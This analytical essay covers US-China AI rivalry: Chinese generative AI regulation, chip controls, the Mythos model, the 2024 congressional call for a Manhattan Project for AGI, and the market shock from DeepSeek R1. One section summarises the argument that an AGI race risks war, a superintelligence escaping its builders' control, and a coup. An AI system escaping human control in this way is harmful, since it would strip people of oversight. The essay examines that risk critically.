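On April 11, 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for services that generate text, images and other content. Companies would have to pass a security assessment before offering such a service to the public. They would also have to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data and outputs, which Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, while Baidu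 and other companies lobbied quietly.

The regulator gave way on a good deal. Comparisons of the two texts by the law firm Slaughter and May and the news site Quartz show these differences:

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Data and outputs | Providers must guarantee truth and accuracy | Providers must take "effective measures" to improve them |
| Research and internal use | No clear exemption | Exempt |
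| Services only for users abroad | No exemption | Exempt |
| Models that break the rules | Strict deadline for correction or retraining | No fixed deadline |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan ($1,400 to $14,000) | No amounts given |

The final rules took effect on August 15. They still required security reviews for public chatbots and loyalty to "core socialist values." MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline from a German think tank that studies China, calls the result a de facto licensing regime. The regulator approved Ernie Bot and ten other models that month. It registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

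Fear of falling behind was one reason for the retreat. Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) described the retreat as an acknowledgment that China needed to compete for global leadership in AI. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed the rules second, ahead of five other bodies, and in Chinese bureaucracy the order of signatures indicates influence. But the agency's prominence could also be explained more simply by China's economic troubles. Growth had dropped to 3.1 percent in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and protests against pandemic lockdowns had broken out within days of ChatGPT's release. The government might have eased the rules for a promising industry even if China had been ahead.

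The evidence fits a commercial rush, which the state encouraged and supervised, better than a national decision to reach AGI first. The government did give up some control for speed, but this was mostly control over speech, since "AI safety" in China had until then largely meant control of content. It also kept a review process that left Ernie Bot waiting five months between its demonstration and its approval for public release. A government running a crash program would probably not have delayed one of its leading companies that long, or let a hundred models compete for scarce chips. *The ChatGPT Rush Hastens China's Race in Artificial Intelligence* (Shan and Chua, 2023) found that the authorities were both promoting and constraining the industry that spring, and that the city of Beijing had promised its companies full support. In November 2023, China also signed the declaration of the first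 international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain.

### What the chip controls now meant

ChatGPT changed what Chinese companies stood to lose from the export controls, though the controls themselves stayed the same. The ban on Nvidia's best chips had been a general threat to China's computing industry, but after November 2022 companies could see a specific product that such chips made possible. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on a Microsoft supercomputer that used Nvidia processors, and the controls covered the A100, the standard chip for such work. In the March interview, Wang listed "strong computing power" as one of three things that ChatGPT combined, along with big data and strong algorithms.

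*Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams 2025) calls the controls and ChatGPT "two earthquakes," and DigiChina writes of "dual shocks." Together they were worse than either alone, because China found itself behind just after losing access to the advanced chips it most needed to buy to catch up. Singer and Sheehan write that in late 2022 the controls seemed to pose a major, even existential, risk to Chinese AI. Stockpiles and Nvidia's modified chips later kept the damage modest, but nobody could have known that at the time.

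By August 2023 some of the alarm had faded. Boris Van, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, thought Chinese companies could manage with chips two generations old, though not ten.

ChatGPT should have had less effect on Chinese beliefs about American intent. The United States issued its chip export controls in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot's success was not evidence of what American officials had been trying to prevent. Suspicious Chinese observers could still conclude that those officials had anticipated such a breakthrough. The October 2023 revision, which named frontier models as a target, would have made that conclusion more plausible.

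### What Americans concluded

The number of Chinese AI papers had impressed officials in Washington too. Gordon writes that China's perceived strength in AI motivated some of the 2022 chip controls. After ChatGPT's release, the United States appeared to be further ahead than its officials had feared. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader with a larger lead has more reason to accept a pause.

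By August 2023, however, the Biden administration was "increasingly eager to preserve and widen" the American lead, Gordon reported. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lobbied against any regulation of AI, arguing that it would slow American companies. They also opposed a proposed pause in work on advanced AI, saying the pause would help China close the gap.

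Their argument assumes that the American lead is valuable but easily lost. If China were many years behind, a short pause would do little harm, and if chips were the main constraint, China could not have made full use of the time. Andreessen also had money at stake as an investor in technology companies. The argument did not depend on any new evidence about China's pace, so its supporters could make it whether the gap was growing or shrinking. Williams dates the collapse of belief in American leadership to January 2025.

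### Mythos, a model China could not use

The closest later parallel came in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic withheld it from the public. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to more than 40 organizations, none of them Chinese companies, so that they could strengthen their defenses.

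Few Chinese observers openly doubted Anthropic's description of the model, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of early reactions. Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC pointed out that Chinese banks and energy companies use much of the same software as Western ones. Glasswing members could now use the model to help fix flaws in that software, while Chinese vendors would have to find the flaws themselves. The technology outlet Founder Park expected trouble for every laboratory behind the frontier. These laboratories can train on a better model's outputs, a technique called distillation, only if they can use that model.

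*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that Mythos and an OpenAI model were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, had already called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and wanted a Chinese equivalent as a deterrent. His company sells security software and would benefit from an effort to build one. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026), an essay by an official of a Chinese state think tank, describes Glasswing as an "exclusive AI club" and a reason for technological self-reliance.

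Mythos seems to have lowered Chinese estimates of their own pace less than ChatGPT did. Before Mythos was released, Tang Jie, a founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, warned that the gap with American models "may be widening," Egypt Independent reported. In June, when Mythos was widely known, Tang predicted that China would have an equal model before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Tang and China Daily both had reasons to sound optimistic. But Chinese laboratories were already building the same kind of system as Anthropic in 2026, so Mythos could not reveal a neglected technology as ChatGPT had.

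Mythos had a larger effect on beliefs about intent. Chinese officials feared that the United States could turn the model into an offensive weapon and resented being excluded from ordinary use, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* adds that they were drafting sanctions in case Washington acted first, but had no immediate plans to move against American developers. The model also gave the two governments something to discuss. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* notes that in May 2026 AI safety clearly returned to their public agenda for the first time since talks in Geneva two years earlier.

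Some Chinese engineers drew the harsher conclusion that American policy was driven by hostility toward China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes technologists who increasingly hold this view, having once thought that they shared ideals and business sense with their American counterparts. The essay's main example is a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu reasoned that slowing down would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on, and wrote, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." Liu also feared a future in which Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI. Mythos was not the only cause of such views, since Anthropic's support for export controls had also angered many of these engineers. Liu's post was popular and received sympathetic coverage in the Chinese press, but it is better evidence of the mood among engineers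 than of policy in Beijing.

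## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

Congress created the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects national security. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its 12 members, who hold hearings, receive classified briefings and recommend laws. On November 19, 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, the commission sent Congress a report with 32 recommendations. The members approved it unanimously and marked ten recommendations as the most important. The first of these was to create a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

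### What the commission asked for

The recommendation takes up about 130 words of the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The USCC recommends that Congress authorize and fund multiyear executive branch contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also recommends a "DX rating," the Pentagon's top priority for industrial orders. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others, so the rating could put the project ahead of commercial customers waiting for chips or electrical equipment.

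The commission specified no budget, deadline, lead agency or safety conditions. It also defined AGI unclearly, as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." The first part describes roughly human-level ability and the second describes superintelligence, so it is hard to tell when the program would have succeeded.

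AGI did not dominate the launch either. *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (Cleveland, 2024) was mainly about trade and unsafe consumer goods. Its summary of the technology proposals covered export controls, imports, investment reviews and work with partner countries, but not the report's first recommendation.

### Where the idea came from

People in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a project. The idea reached a wider public in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling superintelligent systems, published a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027 and that the survival of the free world was at stake. Kannegieter (2024) objected that the essay's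 timetable depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the shift to resemble early 2020, when officials who had been dismissing Covid shut down the country within weeks. As AI improved, scientists and officials would agree that AGI was close. Congress would then appropriate trillions of dollars, the leading laboratories would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner called this mainly a forecast, but he also defended it as the only sane option, arguing that no startup could keep its models safe from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command the most powerful weapon in the world.

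The commission's version kept the race and the funding but left out the secure site, the chain of command and the concern with safety, which were Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting the government involved. It is unclear whether the commissioners took the idea from his essay. One of them, Michael Kuiken, said in an Axios interview, *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), that he had proposed it.

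Jacob Helberg, another commissioner and an adviser to the head of the defense software company Palantir, made the case publicly. He told Tong in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that countries that are "first to exploit periods of rapid technological change" can often shift the global balance of power. But the first country to exploit a technology need not be the one that invented it. The commission's own report cited a study that found China struggled to adopt AI widely in universities and industry. If the advantage comes from adoption, Helberg's argument supports spreading AI through the American economy at least as well as a crash program to invent AGI.

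### The evidence that China was racing

Helberg also told Tong that "China is racing towards AGI." The AI chapter in the commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024) gave this claim little support. It concluded that China was advancing fast but with "mixed success," and that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass production of the most advanced logic chips. Alibaba's chairman had said that Chinese companies trailed their American peers in AI by at least two years. The share of the world's elite AI researchers working in China had risen from under 3 percent to 12 percent between 2019 and 2022, but 57 percent still worked in the United States.

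This evidence is about pace, and most of it was reassuring for Washington. On intent, the chapter described the Chinese government as wanting economic growth, self-sufficiency and better weapons. It cited a study of Chinese military purchases in 2020 that found 119 AI-related contracts, more than half of them for autonomous vehicles or for intelligence and surveillance. Neither these aims nor these contracts amount to a program to build AGI.

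The journalist Garrison Lovely made this criticism on the day of the release, calling the evidence "threadbare." Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in 793 pages, all of them in the recommendations. Lovely drew a comparison with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens. Lovely also pointed out that the chapter refers to "ChatGPT-3," a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model." These mistakes suggest that no specialist checked the draft, but they are not evidence about what China was doing.

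The commission could answer the charge of thin evidence by noting that it received classified briefings and could put sensitive findings in a secret annex, so its public report may not contain everything the members knew. But Kuiken defended the proposal on other grounds in a February 2025 interview with Axios. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. His colleague Randall Schriver said he worried more about American complacency than about a lack of regulation.

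Kuiken's argument is somewhat persuasive about China's pace, since Chinese laboratories can keep secrets and DeepSeek had surprised many Americans only weeks before the interview. It is less persuasive about China's intent, because no evidence could count against it. In the assurance game, a government that assumes the worst about its rival has fixed its estimate of the rival's restraint below the threshold, and nothing the rival does can raise that estimate.

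### How well the Manhattan Project fits

The US Army ran the original Manhattan Project in secret, though information still leaked to the Soviet Union. Many of the project's scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. A modern version could not be secret in the same way, because the commission proposed it in public and it would need huge data centers that satellites can see.

The Manhattan Project comparison is also weaker on state control. Kuiken told Axios that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program were both contracts with industry, which is what he had in mind for AGI. But in 1942 there was no market for atomic bombs, so nobody would have built one without government money. AI companies already have customers and investors, so a government program would be joining an effort already under way. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and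 Google made at least $350 billion in AI-related capital investments in 2025.

Proponents rely most on the part of the analogy about fear of a rival program, but it is a poor precedent for them. The Manhattan Project began partly because of a mistaken belief about Germany's pace. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and American investigators had largely established this by late 1944. The work continued anyway, and the first test took place two months after Germany surrendered.

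A bomb is also a single device that either works or doesn't. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* suggests that AGI may instead be "intelligence on tap," which thousands of industries combine with their own tools and data to make different products. Most military technology is already like this, and governments keep its secrets without taking over every industry that supplies it. The essay also raises the question of which hard step the United States could stop China from reproducing.

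The name can affect how a rival interprets the proposal. The Apollo program was also a race, but it was civilian and largely public. The Manhattan Project produced a weapon that the United States used twice within a month of the first test. A Chinese official could reasonably take the name as a sign of what Washington would do with AGI.

### The Manhattan Trap

A month after the commission's report, Katzke and Futerman published the most direct argument against its first recommendation. They accept the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence and argue that, if those assumptions are true, the race is too dangerous to run.

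Their first assumption is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, the technology would have to improve so suddenly that rivals could not keep up. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since a country that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons would not be defenseless. The second assumption is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Otherwise, China would have no reason to race the United States.

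War is the earliest danger. If superintelligence can disarm a nuclear power, China has to regard an American project as a threat to its existence, and it might attack data centers or chip factories before the project is finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid an attack:

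- China might not realize what is at stake, but then it would not be racing either.
- The United States might hide the project, but the construction, the energy use and the movements of researchers would probably give it away.
- China might hold off because it expected to win, but only in a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

If Chinese spies can steal the work, the United States is paying for both countries' programs. Better security could prevent that, but it would also give China more reason to use force.

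The next danger is losing control of the system. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. It would be harder to control because the sudden improvement that makes it decisive would leave little time to develop safeguards. A race would also move money and people away from that work.

Even if the United States won the race with a fully controlled system, American democracy might not be safe. The few officials or executives in charge of the system would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over China, which would make a coup much easier. A race increases this risk because the work has to be fast and secret, with little public oversight.

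Katzke and Futerman conclude that these dangers make the contest a trust dilemma, in which each country should hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. In their example, the United States is about to finish a superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would therefore build. It would stop only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build one.

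That threshold is far stricter than the 1/9 implied by the payoffs in the same paper. The example leaves out war and the threat to democracy. If these raised the total risk of building to 50 percent, the United States would need to be only 50 percent sure of China's restraint. Lowering the threshold to 1/9 would require a total risk of almost 90 percent. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. Their argument therefore shows that the case for racing undermines itself to some degree, but not that it does so enough to make restraint the better choice.

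### The case for racing anyway

Someone who favors a race can accept all three dangers and reply that mutual restraint is not an option. Private companies are already building toward AGI, and commercial competition may push them to cut corners. The realistic alternative to a government project would then be a private race with weak security. *America's Superintelligence Project* asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If so, the laboratories' precautions are of limited use, because China can steal their models and run them without those precautions.

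Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead would give a country time to address the safety problem. A country months ahead of its rival can "spend some of" its lead, for instance by delaying a training run when test results look worrying, while a country level with its rival would risk falling behind if it did the same.

Katzke and Futerman's argument about war is also an answer to this, because a large lead gives China the most reason to attack. They think an agreement is possible because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centers in the world, which inspectors could tell apart from ordinary commercial ones. But they acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. The disagreement is therefore partly about the technical question of whether a secret project could be detected. Aschenbrenner's plan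 also depended on detection, since he wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce limits on other countries' programs.

Another reply is to drop the assumption of a decisive advantage. The commission wrote that AI could "reshape the global balance of power," but it did not say that AI would disarm China. If the benefits arrive gradually, most of the trap disappears. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the United States can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. But this also weakens the case for a Manhattan Project, because a country that comes second in a gradual contest can catch up.

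### What came of the proposal

House Speaker Mike Johnson welcomed the report within hours. In a social media post quoted in Fang's *Bipartisan Panel Urges Congress to Revoke China's Trade Privileges*, he wrote that Congress would keep using the commission's conclusions "to combat China" but didn't mention AGI. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg cautioned in *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations* that Congress often does not act on the commission's ideas, though it thought the incoming Trump administration might take up some of them. In February 2025 the commissioners were still circulating the report among lawmakers, who were mostly occupied with the budget.

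The project did not follow. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the essay's forecasts with events up to May 21, 2026, and found that most of those on technology and infrastructure were holding up while most of the political ones were not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, the law behind priority ratings such as DX, for a project of this kind. Dubach calls the verdict provisional because some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028 or later.

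The commission turned to other priorities. The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is a new agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. A staff paper the commission published in March 2026 repeated the 2024 definition of AGI, but in it Luong argued that China was seeking leadership through widespread adoption of AI rather than "a single breakthrough model." Luong left open whether China preferred this approach or was responding to the shortage of chips.

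The Manhattan Project reappeared in official language on November 24, 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission. In the order, as printed in the Federal Register, Trump declared that America was in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI, cited the administration's AI Action Plan as part of the effort to win it, and called for work "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*, reports that members of the administration also compared the mission's scale to the Apollo program's.

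The mission's goal was much less alarming than its language. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) says the aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science. Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes "Genesis Mission" to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* says the department is to build an AI platform for researchers that draws on federal computing resources. This is a science program rather than a plan to acquire AGI before China does. The commission may have helped make the comparison familiar, but a simpler explanation for its use is that the Energy Department and its laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, as the order points out.

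### What Beijing could learn from it

The recommendation was weak evidence that the government intended to race China to AGI, because it did not commit anyone who controlled a budget. The commission also had a reputation for hawkish proposals, so it might well have made this one even if the government had no such intention.

Suppose Chinese leaders put the chance of American restraint at 75 percent, and think the commission would make such a proposal with 80 percent probability if the government meant to race and 60 percent if it didn't. The proposal would lower their odds of restraint from 3:1 to 2.25:1, or about 69 percent, still just above the two-thirds threshold in the earlier example. If Congress had instead funded the program, and they thought funding was ten times as likely under a government that meant to race, their estimate would have fallen from 75 percent to 23 percent.

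The proposal still had some value as evidence. All 12 members had approved the report, so appointees of both parties evidently found a call to race for AGI acceptable. A Chinese reader might also have given it more weight than it deserved, since official bodies in Beijing rarely publish major proposals that the leadership has not approved. However, Biden and Xi had met in Peru only days earlier, and Xi had reportedly called for more dialogue and cooperation. But Biden was about to leave office, so his administration's conduct was a poor guide to the next one's.

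There is little sign that the recommendation changed minds in Beijing. *US report on China slammed* (Xu and Yang, 2024), published in the state-run China Daily nine days after the release, opened with the commission's proposals on trade, industry and consumer products, and quoted experts who thought the report made Washington look weak and defensive. Chinese leaders had suspected American intentions since at least the ZTE ban of 2018, and the chip controls had given them much stronger evidence. They could estimate how fast the United States was moving from American companies' spending on data centers, which did not depend on whether Congress took up the commission's idea.

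## What DeepSeek R1 showed, and why share prices fell

The USCC report that called for a race to AGI also concluded that the United States led in AI models. Two months later, on January 20, 2025, DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 for free. R1 could reason roughly as well as OpenAI's o1, one of the best models then on sale. DeepSeek had built it on V3, a general-purpose model released in late December 2024. By Sunday, January 26, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On Monday, Nvidia lost 17 percent of its market value. Channels TV's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600bn In Value As Chinese AI Firm Jolts Shares* (2025) put the loss at $589 billion, while Daily Sabah's *Global selloff sheds $600B off Nvidia's value as DeepSeek jolts AI sector* (2025) put it at $593 billion and called it a one-day record for any company.

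### Reasoning at a low price

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before answering. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank, describes R1 as broadly level with o1 on mathematics and science. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time, which saves computing power. It also showed users its reasoning, which was unusual at the time.

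R1's price was more surprising than its ability. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for o1-preview, an early version of o1, at $15 and $60. Even GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that did not reason in this way, cost more than four times as much as R1.

A low price alone proves little about efficiency, because a company can sell below cost to win customers. But R1's weights were public, so any cloud company could run the model and measure what it cost to run. Amazon, Microsoft and Google soon offered it on their own platforms (Zhao, 2025, *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*). *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) reports that OpenAI cut its prices twice within days and released another reasoning model,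 o3-mini, on January 31.

### What the training figures leave out

The most famous number from that month, the $6 million that DeepSeek supposedly spent on R1, comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which gives $5.576 million. That figure covers the computing for V3's training but leaves out earlier research and trial runs to test design choices. The step from V3 to R1 relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers to practice problems. Taboga reports that a peer-reviewed account later put the computing for that stage at about $294,000. That figure became widely known only in September 2025, so it can't have moved share prices in January.

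Comparisons with American spending were often careless. Stanford's AI Index estimated the cost of the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 at $79 million, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at $170 million and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at $192 million. DeepSeek's $5.576 million is the same kind of cost, so the comparison is fair, although GPT-4 was almost two years old and training had become cheaper since. Comparing DeepSeek's figure with the billions that American companies were spending on data centers is much less fair, because data centers train many models and also serve customers.

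Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, reports that most analysts thought the true cost was far higher than DeepSeek's figure. An analyst at the investment bank Baird called DeepSeek's costs and those of a model built from scratch "not remotely comparable," because DeepSeek had drawn on existing research. Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which export controls barred from sale to China. On January 29 OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled its models, which would mean that R1 was cheap partly because OpenAI had already paid to develop those models.

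Despite these objections, the $5.576 million figure could still be accurate for what it measured, because a company can own 50,000 chips and use only a small share of their time on one training run. But it is a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to spend to match DeepSeek, since the newcomer would also have to pay for the chips, the staff and the failed experiments. DeepSeek's own report listed what the figure excluded, which should have kept investors from mistaking it for the full cost of a frontier model.

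### Why the reaction took a week

Nvidia's share price collapsed on January 27, although the V3 report had been available since December 27 and R1's price and weights since January 20. Share prices are supposed to respond as soon as news is public. American markets were closed on January 20, but they were open for the next four days, and nothing important about the model changed before the collapse.

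The difference was that more people were paying attention. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) tracked posts about DeepSeek in 17 communities on the social network Bluesky. After January 20, posts rose slightly in the groups closest to the technology, such as AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers. Posts in groups further from it stayed mostly flat until January 27, when they surged in nearly every group. Bluesky users are not a sample of investors, and many of the later posts may have been about the sell-off itself. But American Google searches for DeepSeek, which Zhao uses as a measure of market attention, had also been climbing since the release and peaked on January 28.

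Taboga attributes the delay to the time it took for figures on the app's use and outside analyses of the model to circulate. This seems right, because few fund managers could judge a technical report, but all of them could understand that an app had overtaken ChatGPT. The ranking was almost no evidence of DeepSeek's training costs, but investors who saw it could expect others to hear of the company soon. That gave even those who doubted the $6 million figure a reason to sell quickly. The expectation shock therefore came a week after the release, and its effect on markets depended as much on publicity as on the model.

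### Cheaper AI or a smaller American lead

Two explanations for the fall circulated from the first day, often in the same article. Fortune (2025) wrote that DeepSeek raised questions about America's technological dominance, and also quoted Vey-Sern Ling of the bank Union Bancaire Privée, who thought the model could "derail the investment case for the entire AI supply chain" because it showed that powerful AI could cost less.

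If AI has become cheaper to build for everyone, companies may need fewer chips, even if the gap between the US and China stays the same. If instead China has caught up, American developers face a stronger competitor, but demand for chips wouldn't necessarily fall. It might even rise, since closer competition gives both sides a reason to spend more.

The pattern of losses favors the first explanation. From the close on Friday, January 24, to Monday's close, Nvidia fell 17.0 percent and an index of American-listed chip companies fell 9.1 percent. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, which build or run data centers with Nvidia's chips, each fell by at least 8.7 percent, according to NBC DFW (2025). The large companies that buy those chips and also develop AI did much better. Alphabet lost 4.2 percent and Microsoft 2.1 percent, while Amazon gained 0.2 percent and Meta 1.9 percent. These closing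 prices, from Taboga, contradict Confino's report the next day that all four had tumbled. The Dow Jones average of large American companies finished Monday higher.

Some of this also fits the second explanation, since a stronger Chinese competitor would hurt Alphabet and Microsoft. But OpenAI and Anthropic had the most to lose from such a competitor, and neither was publicly traded. So the January share prices are good evidence that investors expected weaker demand for chips, but they don't reliably show whether investors thought the American lead had shrunk.

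Analysts at several banks, including Mizuho and Raymond James, disagreed with the sellers. They argued that cheaper AI would attract more users and so increase demand for computing rather than reduce it. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, so the slump that investors feared in January 2025 did not come. This doesn't show whether R1 raised or lowered demand, because revenue might have risen further without it.

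### What the event studies found

Event studies need an estimate of the return that a share would have had without the event. In the simplest version,

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return),

where α is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat and β measures how strongly it moves with the market. If a share has a β of 1.5 and an α of zero, and the market falls 2 percent, the expected return is −3 percent. If the share in fact falls 5 percent, the abnormal return is −2 percent. Adding up these daily figures gives the cumulative abnormal return.

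Zhao used a more elaborate version of this method to study who gained from R1. Zhao searched the 2023 and 2024 earnings calls of 3,474 US companies, excluding AI developers and makers of computers and electronics, for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model," and classified the 733 companies that had used any of them as highly exposed to generative AI. From January 21 to January 28, 2025, these companies' abnormal returns were about 1.2 percentage points higher than those of the rest. The 733 companies were worth $16.7 trillion together, so their relative gain was roughly $200 billion, or about a third of Nvidia's loss.

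Cheaper AI would explain this result well. The advantage was larger for small, young and cash-poor companies, which had the most to gain from a free model. It was also larger for companies with more reason to guard their data, such as those that spend heavily on research, because R1 let them run a strong model on their own machines. The effect lasted for at least a month. AI developers and hardware suppliers, a separate group, had an average abnormal return of −4.6 percent.

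However, Stargate could also have lifted companies with an interest in AI. Donald Trump announced this $500 billion private plan for AI data centers soon after taking office on January 20. Zhao found that companies that had discussed tariffs did not show the same gain, but this does not rule out an effect from Stargate. It helps more that the result also held from January 24 to 28 alone, after the announcement. The paper is a preliminary draft, and a difference of 1.2 points is small compared with the ordinary swings of individual shares.

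Studies of other groups are less informative. *Silicon Disruption* (2025), described in its full title as an event study of R1's "breakthrough impact," found a significant negative reaction among American chip companies and a stronger one among specialized AI service companies than among larger firms.

Chinese AI shares moved the other way. Dongjun Li's *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch* (2025) found an average cumulative abnormal return of 5.9 percent for 152 AI companies listed in mainland China over the ten trading days after the release. The 38 companies that supply computing power, such as makers of chips and servers, averaged 15.1 percent. Their gains are hard to explain if R1 simply reduced the need for computing, because Chinese suppliers should then have fallen along with Nvidia. Perhaps investors expected Chinese AI companies to grow and to buy their hardware in China.

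Li's results are weak evidence, however. When Li measured the same 152 companies against an index of smaller Chinese companies, the ten-day gain shrank to 1.1 percent and the twenty-day result became a loss of 4.2 percent. The statistical tests also treat each company's daily return as a separate observation, although shares in one industry tend to move together, so the results look more certain than they are. Zhao also found a larger effect in China than in the United States. Of more than 900 Chinese companies that Zhao contacted about their use of DeepSeek, mostly in March 2025, 23.2 percent had already deployed it and 31.6 percent planned to.

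### Kimi K3, a second Chinese surprise

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its weights ten days later, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as R1, and was the largest open-weight model yet. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, gave it 57 on an index of general ability, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. Moonshot acknowledged in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trailed both.

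K3 was thus about as close to the frontier in ability as R1 had been, but it was much more expensive. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, nearly seven times R1's price for output. GPT-5.6 Sol cost more per token, at $5 and $30, but K3 used about twice as many tokens as the median model to complete the same tests. Running the full set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, 29 percent less than with GPT-5.6 Sol but 3.8 times as much as with Grok 4.5, a somewhat weaker American model. K3 was also the slowest of the six models that Taboga compared. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked it second only to Fable 5 on a test of office work, but K3 took nearly an hour per task.

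Kimi K3 was also expensive to run, even though its weights were open. Max Weinbach, an analyst at the research firm Creative Strategies, said in Ji and Pedone's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (2026) that running it well required Nvidia equipment costing $4 million to $6 million per rack. A model that needs such equipment gives investors little reason to expect weaker demand for Nvidia's chips.

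Taboga compares share prices around the two releases:

| | R1: January 24–27, 2025 | K3: July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Zhipu | No data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
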